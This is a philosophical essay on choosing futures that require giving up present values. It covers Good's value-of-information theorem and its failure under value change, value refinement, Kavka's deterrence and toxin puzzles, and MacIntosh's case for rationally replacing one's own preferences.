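# Choosing futures that require giving up present values

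## How replacing values differs from being uncertain

An agent, meaning a person or machine that makes choices, may want a certain kind of future and find that it can bring that future about only by giving up the values that make it want it. Suppose a leader who hates violence could prevent a war only by becoming someone who would really want revenge if an enemy attacked. Philosophers disagree about whether she should change her values, commit herself to retaliating without changing them, or refuse.

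People can also hesitate because they are uncertain about something, and a remedy for uncertainty can do harm when the real problem is a change of values. For example, a farmer who wants the largest harvest may not know whether the summer will be dry. She is uncertain what outcome each act will have, and a good forecast would solve her problem.

Other people have the facts and still hesitate, because they do not know what they value or what their values imply. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), an essay on whether human values can change, describes Fin, a man who is unsure where he stands on the moral status of animals. (A machine that has to learn its users' wishes is similarly uncertain, but about someone else's values.) Clara, from the same essay, has a vague idea of honesty. She takes it to mean not knowingly saying false things, and has never considered whether it also forbids misleading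 people with true statements. When she decides that it does, she makes the value more exact without giving up anything she firmly held.

Suppose Anna eats meat without misgivings, but knows that a year of work at an animal sanctuary would convince her that animals have moral standing, and that she would then stop eating it. She need not be uncertain about anything, since she knows what she values now, what she would value afterwards and how she would live in either case. Neither a forecast nor reflection on what she already cares about would help her, because the year would replace values she holds clearly.

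Ammann also uses the label "value development" for cases where someone, say Bob, still values courage but comes to value compassion as well. If the two conflict and Bob chooses compassion, he acts on a ranking he would once have rejected. When we ask what an agent gives up, he then belongs in the same group as Anna.

Philosophers have described the difference between Fin and Anna in various ways. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes a change in someone's beliefs about their final goals from a change in the goals themselves. Final goals, or final values, are things someone cares about for their own sake and not as a means to something else. His example of a change in goals is a person who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, though they may not even like children now. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must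 Fail*, distinguishes extrinsic preferences, which depend on beliefs, from intrinsic ones. Decision theory has a well-developed account of changes in extrinsic preferences, such as when someone who wants an umbrella because she expects rain stops wanting it after the forecast improves. Spohn argues that it has no comparable account of foreseen changes in intrinsic preferences. In his view, even a decision tree that records the agent's beliefs and utilities (numbers for how strongly it prefers each outcome) at every branch is incomplete, because two situations can have the same tree and still require different actions.

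### What free information guarantees

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that applies to the farmer. It concerns agents who maximize expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It shows that such an agent never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" rules out costs in money, time and opportunity.

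Let the agent choose among acts A₁, A₂ and so on, under hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on about the world, and let u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ) be the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. An observation has possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Good proved that

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ) ≥ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ)

The right side is the agent's expected utility if it picks the best single act without looking at the result. The left side is its expected utility if it looks first and picks the best act for whatever result it sees, averaged over the results according to their probabilities. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked could still pick the same act whatever it saw, and would then do exactly as well as without looking. Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that may set a separate tax regime in each state. By its own measure, the government must do at least as well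 as it would with one regime for everybody. The gain from looking is strictly positive when no single act is best after every possible result.

Suppose option A yields 10 or 0 with equal chance, and option B always yields 4. An agent that has to choose now takes A, for an expected payoff of 5. If it can first learn A's outcome without reducing its payoff, it takes A when A yields 10 and B otherwise. Its expected payoff is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, so the information is worth 2.

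### Why the guarantee fails when values change

Good's inequality uses the same u on both sides, both to choose the act after the evidence comes in and to measure how well the agent has done. Skyrms makes this assumption explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must be certain that it will revise its beliefs properly and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. He imagines a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly from the experiment and then deliberately picks the worst act available. Free evidence has no guaranteed value for such a person. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz explicitly assumes in his own reconstruction that the agent's basic desires do not change.

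An agent's utility function assigns a utility to every outcome. Call its present one u₀ and the one it will have later v. After the change v does the choosing. If the agent judges the prospect now, u₀ still does the scoring, and the left side of the inequality becomes

Σₖ P(Eₖ) Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u₀(aᵥ(Eₖ), Hᵢ)

where aᵥ(Eₖ) is the act that v ranks highest after result Eₖ. The maximum over u₀ has gone, and the proof went through only because of it. With the same two options:

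| How the agent chooses | If A would pay 10 | If A would pay 0 | Expected payoff by u₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, by u₀ | A | A | 5 |
| After learning, by u₀ | A | B | 7 |
| After learning, by a v that always prefers B | B | B | 4 |
| After learning, by a v that reverses u₀ | B | A | 2 |

An agent that comes to prefer B gets 4 by its old values, less than if it had chosen without the information at the start. The bottom row shows Skyrms's compulsive loser, whose values are reversed. Without the information, this agent would choose B, which has the lower average by u₀, 4. With the information, it can pick the worse act by u₀ in each case, which lowers the score to 2. The later agent's knowledge can therefore be harmful by the old values.

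Not every change of values reduces the value of waiting. If v adds a bonus of less than 6 to option B, the agent still takes A when A is worth 10, so waiting is still worth the full 7. If the agent instead thinks that, with probability p, it will come to prefer B whatever it learns while waiting, it expects 7(1 − p) + 4p, or 7 − 3p, from waiting. This is more than the 5 it expects from choosing now as long as p is below two-thirds. But the agent has to do this calculation and can no longer assume that waiting is better.

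Economists have studied similar problems. Jakobsen (2017), in *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information*, models a decision maker who ranks sources of information knowing that a second, perhaps with other preferences, will use them to choose. An agent that expects its values to change is like the first decision maker, and its future self is like the second. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, consider someone who could learn for free how much a pleasure will harm them later. Because their preferences shift with time and they cannot bind their future conduct, they may rationally stop learning. In the model, deliberate ignorance leads to better outcomes than full learning for all of the person's successive selves. Brocas and Carrillo (2000), in *The value of information when preferences are dynamically inconsistent*, add that people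 may make an irreversible investment at an expected loss, purely to avoid getting information later. These models involve one person's conflicting preferences about timing rather than a replacement of final values, so they apply to Anna only by analogy. They do show that even a small disagreement between present and future selves can break the guarantee.

*Dynamic Consistency, Subjective Beliefs and Valuable Information* (Galanis, 2021) gives a result in the other direction. It finds that for a single decision maker, a positive value of information characterizes one direction of dynamic consistency, which is roughly the property that later preferences agree with earlier plans. The link between wanting information and trusting one's later choices therefore does not depend only on Good's proof.

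### Exceptions that have nothing to do with values

Good's theorem has other exceptions, in which the agent's values stay the same. The best known are strategic. If everyone could learn in advance whose house will burn down, nobody could buy fire insurance, and owners who would have liked to share the risk would be worse off for the free information. Bostrom notes that the usual model of the value of information excludes such cases by assuming that agents are not transparent to one another. It also excludes cases where someone cares about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, such as Schwarz's example of a reader who wants to enjoy a crime novel and is better off not finding out who the villain is.

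Some exceptions to Good's theorem depend on the theory of choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to take both. Skyrms supposes that the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential decision theorist, who ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, refuses to look, because he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. According to Skyrms, Good's theorem still holds under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, though Schwarz has cases against that too.

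Others come from the quality of the evidence. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock face with sixty positions and no marks, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. So after a glance, the wrong answer to "odd or even?" always seems more likely. Suppose bets on odd and on even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win. A sensible person who has not looked declines both, and one who has looked buys the losing one. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) deals with agents who have a range of probabilities and judge each act by its worst expected value. Free information can harm these agents if they must act on it, but never if they may ignore it. An agent whose values change can't rely on that option, because the changed agent would decide whether to ignore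 the evidence.

In all these cases, a person uses the same ranking to make a choice and to judge it, and the guarantee fails for some other reason. Replacing values breaks the guarantee even when the evidence is exact, gathering it takes no resources, and no one else exists.

### A theorem for unclear values

Good's result concerns facts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a counterpart for people like Clara, whose values are still coarse. The paper begins with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange together and both claim it. Their interests seem to conflict completely until they talk and learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The option "divide the orange" therefore includes a division that gives each of them everything they wanted.

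London and Mohseni model this with the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It treats acts, states of the world and outcomes as propositions in one algebra, whereas the decision theory Good used treats them as separate kinds of thing. Every proposition except a contradiction has both a probability and a desirability. The algebra has no smallest elements, so "I divide the orange" splits into "I divide it and keep the seeds" and "I divide it and keep the rind", and those can split again. Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory, as the peek into the box showed, so London and Mohseni rely instead on two assumptions of their own.

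An agent refines an act A when it notices two ways of carrying it out, B₁ and B₂, and puts "A and B₁" and "A and B₂" on its list of options in place of plain A. Beforehand it does not know how it will value them. It has only a probability distribution over their utilities u₁ and u₂, and over q, the probability of B₁ given A. The Refinement Reflection Principle requires that

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

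so the agent's present value for A equals the value it expects to give A after thinking harder. If it already expected to think better of A, it should think better of A now. The other assumption, refinement uncertainty, is that u₁ and u₂ have some chance of being different.

These assumptions imply that refining the act the agent currently likes best has strictly positive expected value. The larger of two numbers is at least their weighted average, and exceeds it when the numbers differ and both weights are positive. The expected value of that average is U₀(A), so the expected maximum is higher than U₀(A). Say that an agent values "move to the city" at 5. It thinks reflection is equally likely to reveal two equally probable versions of the move, worth 8 and 2, or no difference at all. The move's expected value stays at 5 either way, but in the first case the agent can choose the version worth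 8, so before reflecting it expects to end with ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5. If each round of reflection takes away a fixed amount of value and successive rounds add less and less, the agent should continue until the next round would take away more than it is expected to add.

The gain depends on being able to choose between the refined options. Someone who splits "marry" into a happy and an unhappy marriage has drawn a distinction but has no new option, so the theorem does not show that she gains. The model handles this by counting refined propositions as acts, which is a substantial condition in practice.

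London and Mohseni apply the idea to agents whose values conflict. A person who cares about both compassion and honesty may have to choose between an act that serves compassion and one that serves honesty, with no exchange rate between the two values. Refinement sometimes reveals a third act that is better on both counts, so the person does not need an exchange rate. London and Mohseni prove only that finding such an act has a positive probability, provided the agent has not ruled it out.

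Their result for zero-sum games is more surprising, since Good's theorem is weakest in strategic settings. Two players each have two acts, and their payoffs are exactly opposed. One player splits an act into two variants, which shifts each player's payoffs by amounts that average zero. When both players prefer the same variant, the other drops out of equilibrium play, so play tends to keep the good surprises and discard the bad ones. The expected total payoff in the best equilibrium then rises above zero. The players must think the surprises might not be perfectly opposed, which excludes chess and poker. The proof requires a stronger condition, that the surprises have no tendency to run in opposite directions. The theorem concerns the sum of the two payoffs and does not guarantee that the player who split the act benefits.

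In bargaining, both sides gain in expectation. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their payoffs without a deal. If two parties who could only split a good in half discover that it has two parts they weight differently, each can take more of the part it prefers. In the extreme case of the orange, both payoffs double. In their proof, London and Mohseni assert that neither party's Nash payoff can fall when more deals become possible, but this is not true of the Nash solution in general. The conclusion still holds when the parties are in symmetric positions and the two parts are equally valuable, because a larger product then means a larger expected share for each.

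### What keeps replacement outside the theorem

London and Mohseni consider only cases in which agents specify more precisely the commitments they already endorse. They set aside transformative experiences, which can give a person new preferences, and do not offer their result as a defence of changing one's values. Anna's case also violates the reflection principle. She values a steak dinner at 5 today and expects to find it repugnant in a year, so her present value differs from her expected later value.

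Yet the equations do not exclude every replacement. Suppose a woman plans to retire somewhere else and is indifferent between the coast and the mountains, each worth 5 to her. A drug would make her adore one (8) and dislike the other (2), with a coin toss deciding which. Her expected later value for each place is still 5, so the reflection principle holds, and u₁ and u₂ are certain to differ. By the theorem, the drug then raises her expected utility from 5 to 8. But that gain exists only under the values the drug gives her, since she now rates the two places the same. The theorem has its intended meaning only if the later utilities better measure what the agent already cared about, which is a premise about the change itself that no condition on averages can establish.

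### "I discovered what I really cared about"

In real cases, that premise is seldom settled. Suppose Ines, a lawyer, puts her career ahead of her family for fifteen years. She then takes a year off to nurse her dying father, never goes back to the firm, and says that she discovered what she really cared about. A colleague who has known her all along says that she changed.

Ines thinks she had the same values throughout but was wrong about what they were. The firm rewarded one kind of success and gave her little chance to notice anything else, and the year she spent nursing her father gave her evidence about what she valued. Leaving is then what Good's theorem would lead us to expect, because her utilities stayed the same and better information led to a better choice. Her colleague thinks her old ranking of values was real and governed her decisions for fifteen years, until the year of nursing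 replaced it with another. On this view, the earlier Ines would have counted the result as a loss.

Ines's conduct could reflect either uncertainty or a replacement of her values. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* describes three ways to model such a shift. The first attributes it entirely to new information, the second also lets the agent's prior beliefs change, and the third lets her fundamental desires change. An observer who is free to stipulate what Ines believed can fit any of these models to her record. Her own testimony doesn't settle the question either, because someone whose values had been replaced would judge the old values mistaken by the new ones and very likely use the same words.

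Evidence from before the change is better. If Ines had regretted missed birthdays for years and felt flat after each promotion, the later ranking was already affecting her, and one could have predicted that she would adopt it. If she had been content, there is little evidence that she secretly cared. Ammann makes a similar complaint about latent values in general, that saying a child already has the values it will grow into does not help anyone predict those values. The same problem arises if one replies that a deeper value, such as a wish for a meaningful life, stayed fixed while the means to it changed. Such a value may have stayed fixed, but if it is compatible with anything Ines might have done, it does not explain what she did.

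Ammann also tests whether the change could have gone differently. A child who hates violence may become a pacifist, or may come to support a strong state that keeps the peace. If both were possible, growing up did more than develop a value the child already had. But discoveries also depend on luck, since Ines might never have had the year that taught her, so a fairer test holds the evidence constant. An ideal learner who takes in the same facts in a different order ends with the same beliefs. If nursing before a big promotion would have made Ines devoted to her family, but nursing after it would have made her devoted to the firm, the experiences did something other than inform her.

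The most useful test is one the agent can apply in advance. Skyrms's condition M tests whether someone regards a coming change of belief as learning. She meets it if, when told that she will later give a claim probability r, she gives it probability r now. Ulysses fails it. He expects the sirens to convince him that the rocks are safe, but this doesn't make him think they are any safer now, so he takes precautions. The condition also applies to values. Suppose Ines is told, before the year begins, that by the end of it she will rank her family above her career. If she takes this as a reason to think that family matters more than she had supposed, she expects to learn something from the year. If she takes it only as a forecast of how she will behave, as Ulysses does, she regards the change as a replacement of her values. The woman with the drug also fails the test, because learning that she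 will adore the coast gives her no reason to think it any better, except that she would enjoy it more.

She could be wrong in either direction, because people defer to influences that deserve no trust and resist lessons they later have good reason to be glad of. There may also be no fact for the tests to find. If Ines had simply gone on working and never seriously compared her family with her career, she had no ranking of the two to discover or overturn. She would then be closer to Clara than to Anna, because her values had a gap that the year filled in one of several possible ways.

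## The argument that values can recommend their own replacement

Anna's present values give her no reason to spend a year at the animal sanctuary, because she enjoys eating meat and the year would end that enjoyment. But some people would satisfy their present values better if they had different ones, usually because someone else can tell what they want and responds to it. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, gives everyday examples, such as a borrower whose lender would feel safer if the borrower were less fond of money. He argues that a rational person in the borrower's position will come to want something else. He is replying to two puzzles by another philosopher, Gregory Kavka.

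### Kavka's two puzzles

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a country whose nuclear-armed rival is likely to attack unless the country really intends to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because leaks or spies would expose it. Yet if the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and set back the world's recovery. Kavka supposes that the country's leader would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. The intention is therefore beneficial because it makes an attack less likely, even though carrying it out would cause great harm.

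Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions. When the stakes are this high and the leader will probably never have to retaliate, it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and morally good leader cannot form this intention, because she sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, although a vengeful leader could form it easily. So a good leader may have to make herself a worse person to do the right thing. She could hand the decision to someone eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If neither is available, she can try to turn her future self into someone willing to retaliate, perhaps through a re-education programme. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college in the hope that the other students' habits will rub off.

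*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a simpler case. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and if you pass, you receive the money by ten in the morning and are then free to change your mind about drinking. You may not hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

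Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but you earn the money by intending at midnight to drink it tomorrow afternoon. By that afternoon, you will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. If you see this at midnight, you expect not to drink it, so you do not intend to. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for action much as beliefs depend on evidence, and that people cannot form an intention just because having it would be useful.

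A leader whose intention to retaliate deters the rival never has to act on it, but someone who wins the million by really wanting to drink the toxin will then drink it.

### MacIntosh's argument, step by step

Kavka thought that the good leader would corrupt herself by changing. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, replies that she could change and remain fully rational throughout. His argument has six steps:

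1. A choice is rational only if it maximizes expected utility by the preferences the agent holds when choosing.
2. An agent can rationally intend an act only if the act will be rational when the time comes.
3. In some situations, an agent would do best by its present final values if it held different ones, because others would then act in its favour.
4. By the first premise, it is then rational for the agent to adopt those different values.
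5. Once it holds them, the first premise applies to them, so an act that maximizes on the new values is rational.
6. By the second premise, the agent can now rationally intend that act.

Suppose the leader wants only that people come to as little harm as possible. She sees that the rival would hold back if she preferred to retaliate after an attack. She therefore acquires that preference, and can then sincerely intend to retaliate, because that is what she would most want if the rival attacked. She never acts against what she wants at the time. MacIntosh considers this an advantage over David Gauthier's theory, which allows a useful disposition to justify acts that go against the agent's preferences.

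The argument depends on the words "when choosing" in the first premise. If a rational choice had to serve the values the agent held at the outset, the fifth step would fail, because by those values retaliation only adds harm. MacIntosh defends the premise by arguing that nobody can act from preferences they no longer have. This is a plausible account of acting for a reason, but it does not show that the agent's earlier view of retaliation was mistaken.

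The argument also adds a fourth reason for wanting something. According to MacIntosh, people normally accept three: the thing is objectively good, it is of a kind one already likes, or it leads to something one already wants. Someone who likes Fellini's films has a reason of the second kind to see another, and someone who wants to go to graduate school has a reason of the third kind to want good grades. MacIntosh's fourth reason is that wanting the thing would help to bring about something one already wants. In the toxin case, the only reason to want to drink is what the wanting would bring about, since the drink itself brings only a day of illness.

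In the 1993 paper, MacIntosh turns this into a test for values. An agent's preferences are rational only if having different ones would not do more to bring about what the agent now wants. Most preferences pass, because people who want something generally try to get it. One that fails is a greedy person's desire for as many marbles as possible. He has none, and his neighbour, who is tired of guarding her large collection, offers him five if he comes to want exactly five, and none otherwise.

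### How much the change has to deter

Suppose an attack does 50 units of harm and retaliation adds another 50. The leader puts the chance of an attack at 0.9 if she keeps her values and 0.01 if she truly prefers to retaliate.

| What the leader does | Chance of attack | Harm if attacked | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her values | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
| Comes to prefer retaliation | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
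| Comes to prefer retaliation, break-even case | 0.45 | 100 | 45 |

The leader judges the change by her old values, since she is still using them when she chooses. Call this the current-values test, which a change of values passes if the values held before it favour making it. The leader's change passes because it reduces expected harm from 45 to 1, and the risk of having to retaliate accounts for only half a unit of what remains. Let q be the chance of attack after the change. Expected harm is then 100q, so she gains as long as 100q is less than 45, which means that q has to be below 0.45. In general, if an attack does harm a and has chance p without the change, and retaliation adds harm r, the change is worthwhile when

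q < p · a / (a + r)

The more destructive the retaliation, the more it has to deter. If it added 500 units instead of 50, q would have to be below about 0.08.

A successful bluff would be better still, because nobody would have to retaliate if deterrence failed. A bluff that leaves a chance b of attack has an expected harm of 50b, which is less than 1 only when b is below 0.02. Kavka thinks few real situations have the structure of his puzzle, because bluffing will usually be promising. He adds that a leader can try to change her values while bluffing in case she fails.

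MacIntosh's own calculation is looser. He also assumes that retaliation does 50 units of harm and that the change reduces the chance of attack to 0.01. He counts a world without harm as 100 and a world with attack and retaliation as −100, so the change should be worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98, though he prints 97.9. He then compares this with 50, the harm the leader avoids by not retaliating. But the 50 is a value after an attack has happened, while the 98 is a value before anyone knows whether one will. The two numbers also have different zero points.

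The comparison is easy to repair. If a harmless world scores 100 and the worst world scores 0, replacing the leader's values is worth 99. Keeping them is worth 50 if an attack would then be certain, as in MacIntosh's story, and 55 if its chance would be 0.9. His conclusion still holds, but it depends on the chance of attack if she keeps her values, which his calculation leaves out. If that chance were only 0.015, replacing her values would be the worse choice, with an expected harm of 1 unit rather than 0.75.

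### A final value adopted for instrumental reasons

To deter a rival, the leader must want to retaliate for its own sake, and not only as a means to her old end. If she wanted it only as a means, her wish would lapse as soon as the attack showed that it had failed, and a rival who foresaw this would have nothing to fear.

MacIntosh answers by distinguishing what a preference is for from the reason for acquiring it. An instrumental preference is for something because of what it leads to. The leader has an instrumental reason to acquire her new preference, but the preference itself is for retaliation for its own sake. Similarly, a person might take up chess to please a friend, come to love the game, and keep playing after the friendship ends. The distinction is sound, and the rest of the theory depends on it.

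Since the leader uses her old values to choose her new ones, she should change as little as she can. MacIntosh calls this the "minimum mutilation" required. She should still hate harm in every case except retaliation against an attacker whom her willingness to retaliate could have deterred. Similarly, the person who takes the billionaire's offer should still avoid nausea, except the nausea they had to commit to in order to get the million.

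Expected harm is also lower because the leader's new values give her reason to retaliate only against attackers she could have deterred. If the rival's attack turns out to have been automatic, nothing could have prevented it, so she has no reason to retaliate. If half of the attacks that still occur are automatic, and she can recognize them, expected harm falls from 1 to 0.75.

Real methods of changing values may not be so precise. A re-education programme that made the leader willing to retaliate might also make her cruel to prisoners or quick to start wars. She would have to add the expected harm from these side effects to the 1 unit. In this example the change would still be worthwhile even if the side effects did a good deal of damage, but she would need to estimate that damage roughly beforehand, and afterwards she would no longer have her old values to help her correct a mistake.

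### Whether the old values return after an attack

If the new preference is final, the harm it would do after the rival has attacked gives the leader no reason to give it up, even though it can then do only harm. Her old values counted that harm against the preference, but she would now rather retaliate than prevent further harm, and becoming peaceful again would stop her from retaliating. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, uses the same point against Gauthier, whose agents keep their original preferences and so still have a reason to drop a commitment that has stopped being useful.

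The theory protects new values only against changes that would not serve them. MacIntosh imagines that, after the attack, the leader meets someone who is worried about her character and offers to retaliate on her behalf if she comes to prefer peace. Given her new values, she should accept and become peaceful again, because that would bring about the retaliation she wants. An agent that follows the theory could therefore pass through many sets of values as its circumstances changed.

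David Lewis (1984) argues in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that implanting an intention to retaliate would require implanting a desire that could motivate it. If this desire did not fit with the agent's other desires, acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would serve one desire and frustrate the rest. MacIntosh replies that the leader has to change her whole ranking, so that after an attack she prefers retaliation to everything else. This answers Lewis, but it makes the change harder to bring about, because a leader who wanted to retaliate but was still horrified at the thought of the victims would not have changed enough.

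### Whether preferences should answer to their objects

Beliefs should follow evidence about what they concern, so it is irrational to believe something because somebody offers money for it. If preferences work the same way, the leader should want retaliation only if there is something good about retaliation. The usefulness of wanting it would be as irrelevant to the preference as the money is to the belief.

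MacIntosh quotes a referee report on the 1992 paper in which Kavka pressed this point. If each preference is justified only by serving an earlier one, Kavka saw no reason why it should matter to us whether any of them is satisfied. MacIntosh replies that the chain can stop at a final preference, because having a final preference for something already means caring whether it happens. A person born with a liking for chocolate doesn't need a further reason for it, and can rationally keep it unless some other preference would bring them more chocolate.

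This is a good reply for anyone who thinks, as David Hume did, that final desires are not open to rational criticism. It removes the regress and gives such a person at least one way to criticize a final desire. It is much less convincing to someone who thinks killing innocent people is objectively bad. MacIntosh suggests that if it is objectively good to prefer retaliation, then retaliation must also be good in these unusual circumstances. But the preference is good because it frightens the rival, and we learn nothing new from this about the people whom retaliation would kill. Skyrms's test for learning supports the same conclusion, because hearing that she will come to want retaliation gives the leader no reason to think better of it now.

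MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, goes further, arguing that theories with a fixed objective aim are inconsistent. Such a theory might hold that everyone should promote the objective good and nobody may intend to act against it. If a pill would give the leader the intention to retaliate, then under this theory she must take it, because deterrence promotes the good, and must not take it, because it would give her a forbidden intention. MacIntosh concludes that a consistent theory has to let the aim change. On one version of his proposal, what counts as a good state of affairs depends on the situation of the people trying to bring it about.

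The contradiction arises only if the theory forbids people to cause any intention it forbids them to have, which a theory need not do. A patient may sensibly take an anaesthetic that will leave him unable to reason for an hour. Lewis similarly treats forming a deterrent intention and carrying it out as separate acts, the first right and the second wrong. On his view, the leader should make herself willing to retaliate but should not retaliate if deterrence fails. A believer in objective value can therefore accept MacIntosh's claim that an agent should sometimes change its values, but reject the further claim that it then has good reason to act on the new ones.

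### The charge of corruption

According to MacIntosh, Kavka's idea of self-corruption covers three changes. The leader might acquire a tendency to act against her own preferences. She might acquire a preference for retaliation that conflicts with her other preferences, together with a tendency to act on it. Or she might acquire a new set of beliefs or preferences by which retaliation is the best choice. MacIntosh agrees that the first two would make her irrational, and so would the third if she came to believe something false because it was useful, for example that retaliation does no harm. He denies that she would be irrational if she kept her beliefs accurate and changed only her preferences. He argues that calling her corrupt requires a standard she fails to meet, and the only one available is her old values, by which changing was the right choice.

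This is right about rationality, since the leader sees the facts correctly, has coherent preferences and acts on them. But her old values recommended only that she become willing to retaliate. By those values, retaliating after an attack would still be wrong, because it would add 50 units of harm for nothing, even though the change that led her to do it was justified. MacIntosh adds that she will have no regrets, since she will look back on her decision with retaliatory values. As in Ines's case, one would expect this after any successful replacement of values, good or bad.

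Kavka was mainly concerned with morality. By corruption he meant becoming someone who gives grossly mistaken weight to reasons, such as a person who cares more about retribution than about the vital interests of innocent people. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, because a justified act would preserve it. Kavka answered that people can lose their virtue without doing anything wrong, by starting a process that they expect to make them worse. He distinguished a driver who speeds to a hospital, risking killing someone by accident, from a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang, risking becoming someone who kills on purpose. The leader takes the same kind of risk as the youth, but has a good reason to take it.

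If a leader is already vengeful and her vengefulness is what deters a rival, Kavka's argument implies that she should not try to become a better person.

Lewis is willing to say that people who stand ready to retaliate did right when they formed the intention, if the case is as Kavka describes, and that they are now prepared to commit a massacre. He thinks the case of good people who deliberately make themselves evil is simpler still, because they are good first and evil afterwards, and nobody needs a single verdict on the whole life. It seems better to describe each stage separately in this way. MacIntosh shows that an agent can change its values without becoming irrational, but the resulting person may still be bad.

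### Whether anyone can change what they want

The toxin contract forbids hypnosis, so it tests whether someone can acquire a preference just by seeing that it would be useful. MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational person could. When people learn that an act would get them something they want, they normally come to want to do it, much as they come to believe a claim when they see good evidence for it. Neither change requires a technique. In the 2013 paper, MacIntosh imagines people whose desires shift automatically whenever a shift would serve them. They never act against their desires, they can make threats and promises that others believe, and they might pity people who can't. He concludes that a fully rational person would be like them.

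The example makes it plausible that such people would be rational and would often do well, but it doesn't show that anyone unlike them is irrational. The argument also has a gap, which MacIntosh credits the philosopher Howard Sobel with pointing out. A proof that it would be good to want the toxin gives you a reason to want to want it, but not obviously a reason to want it. MacIntosh answers that, in these special situations, showing that it is worthwhile to want something also shows that the thing is worth wanting, but this is very nearly the conclusion he has to establish.

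*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller, 2019) reviews several explanations of what stops people from collecting the money in the toxin puzzle. One is that only reasons for an act can be reasons to intend it. But people sometimes decide early just to get a question off their minds, and that benefit comes from the intention alone. Another is that nobody can intend an act that they expect to have no good reason to perform. Alfred Mele offers the counterexample of Ted, who is under a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across. Ted can only choose whether to drink it intentionally or unintentionally, and his intentions last unless he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. Since he will drink anyway, he has no such reason, so he can form the intention and collect the million even though he has no reason to drink.

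Rudy-Hiller's own view is that people can't intend an act if they believe that, when the time comes, they will have no motive that could explain their doing it on purpose. This explains why most people fail and Ted succeeds. It is also compatible with MacIntosh's position, because someone who had come to want this one glass of toxin would have a motive for drinking it. Whether anyone can acquire that preference directly remains in dispute. Elijah Millgram's "Deciding to Desire" and Sydney Shoemaker's reply, "Desiring at Will (and at Pill)", both appear in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998). In 2013 MacIntosh wrote that he still hoped to deal with Millgram's arguments against the idea that people can acquire preferences directly.

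His fallback position is much stronger. If people can't change their values directly, they can look for a pill, a course of conditioning or new companions, and include the method's drawbacks in the calculation. The deterrent preference saves 44 units of harm, so the leader should use a method that is sure to work if its drawbacks amount to less than that. An unreliable method may also be worth trying. If it works with probability s and otherwise changes nothing, it saves 44s units on average, or 4.4 units for a one-in-ten chance. With such a method, the argument doesn't depend on the claim that rational people change automatically.

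### Values that forbid their own abandonment

Many people care about remaining good as well as preventing harm. Kavka describes a Virtue Preservation Principle, under which one should never deliberately make oneself less virtuous, and says that it seems fundamental to morality to many people. MacIntosh accepts that the leader may hold such a principle, or may just want to stay true to who she is. If either matters more to her than preventing the harm, changing her values is not the best way to serve them, so his argument gives her no reason to change.

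This concession considerably narrows the argument, which applies only to people whose values allow their own replacement on the terms offered. If the leader regards becoming vengeful as bad, but no worse than 10 units of harm, she should still change, because changing reduces expected harm by 44 units. If she regards it as worse than 44 units, or refuses to become vengeful however much harm that would prevent, she should keep her values and accept expected harm of 45.

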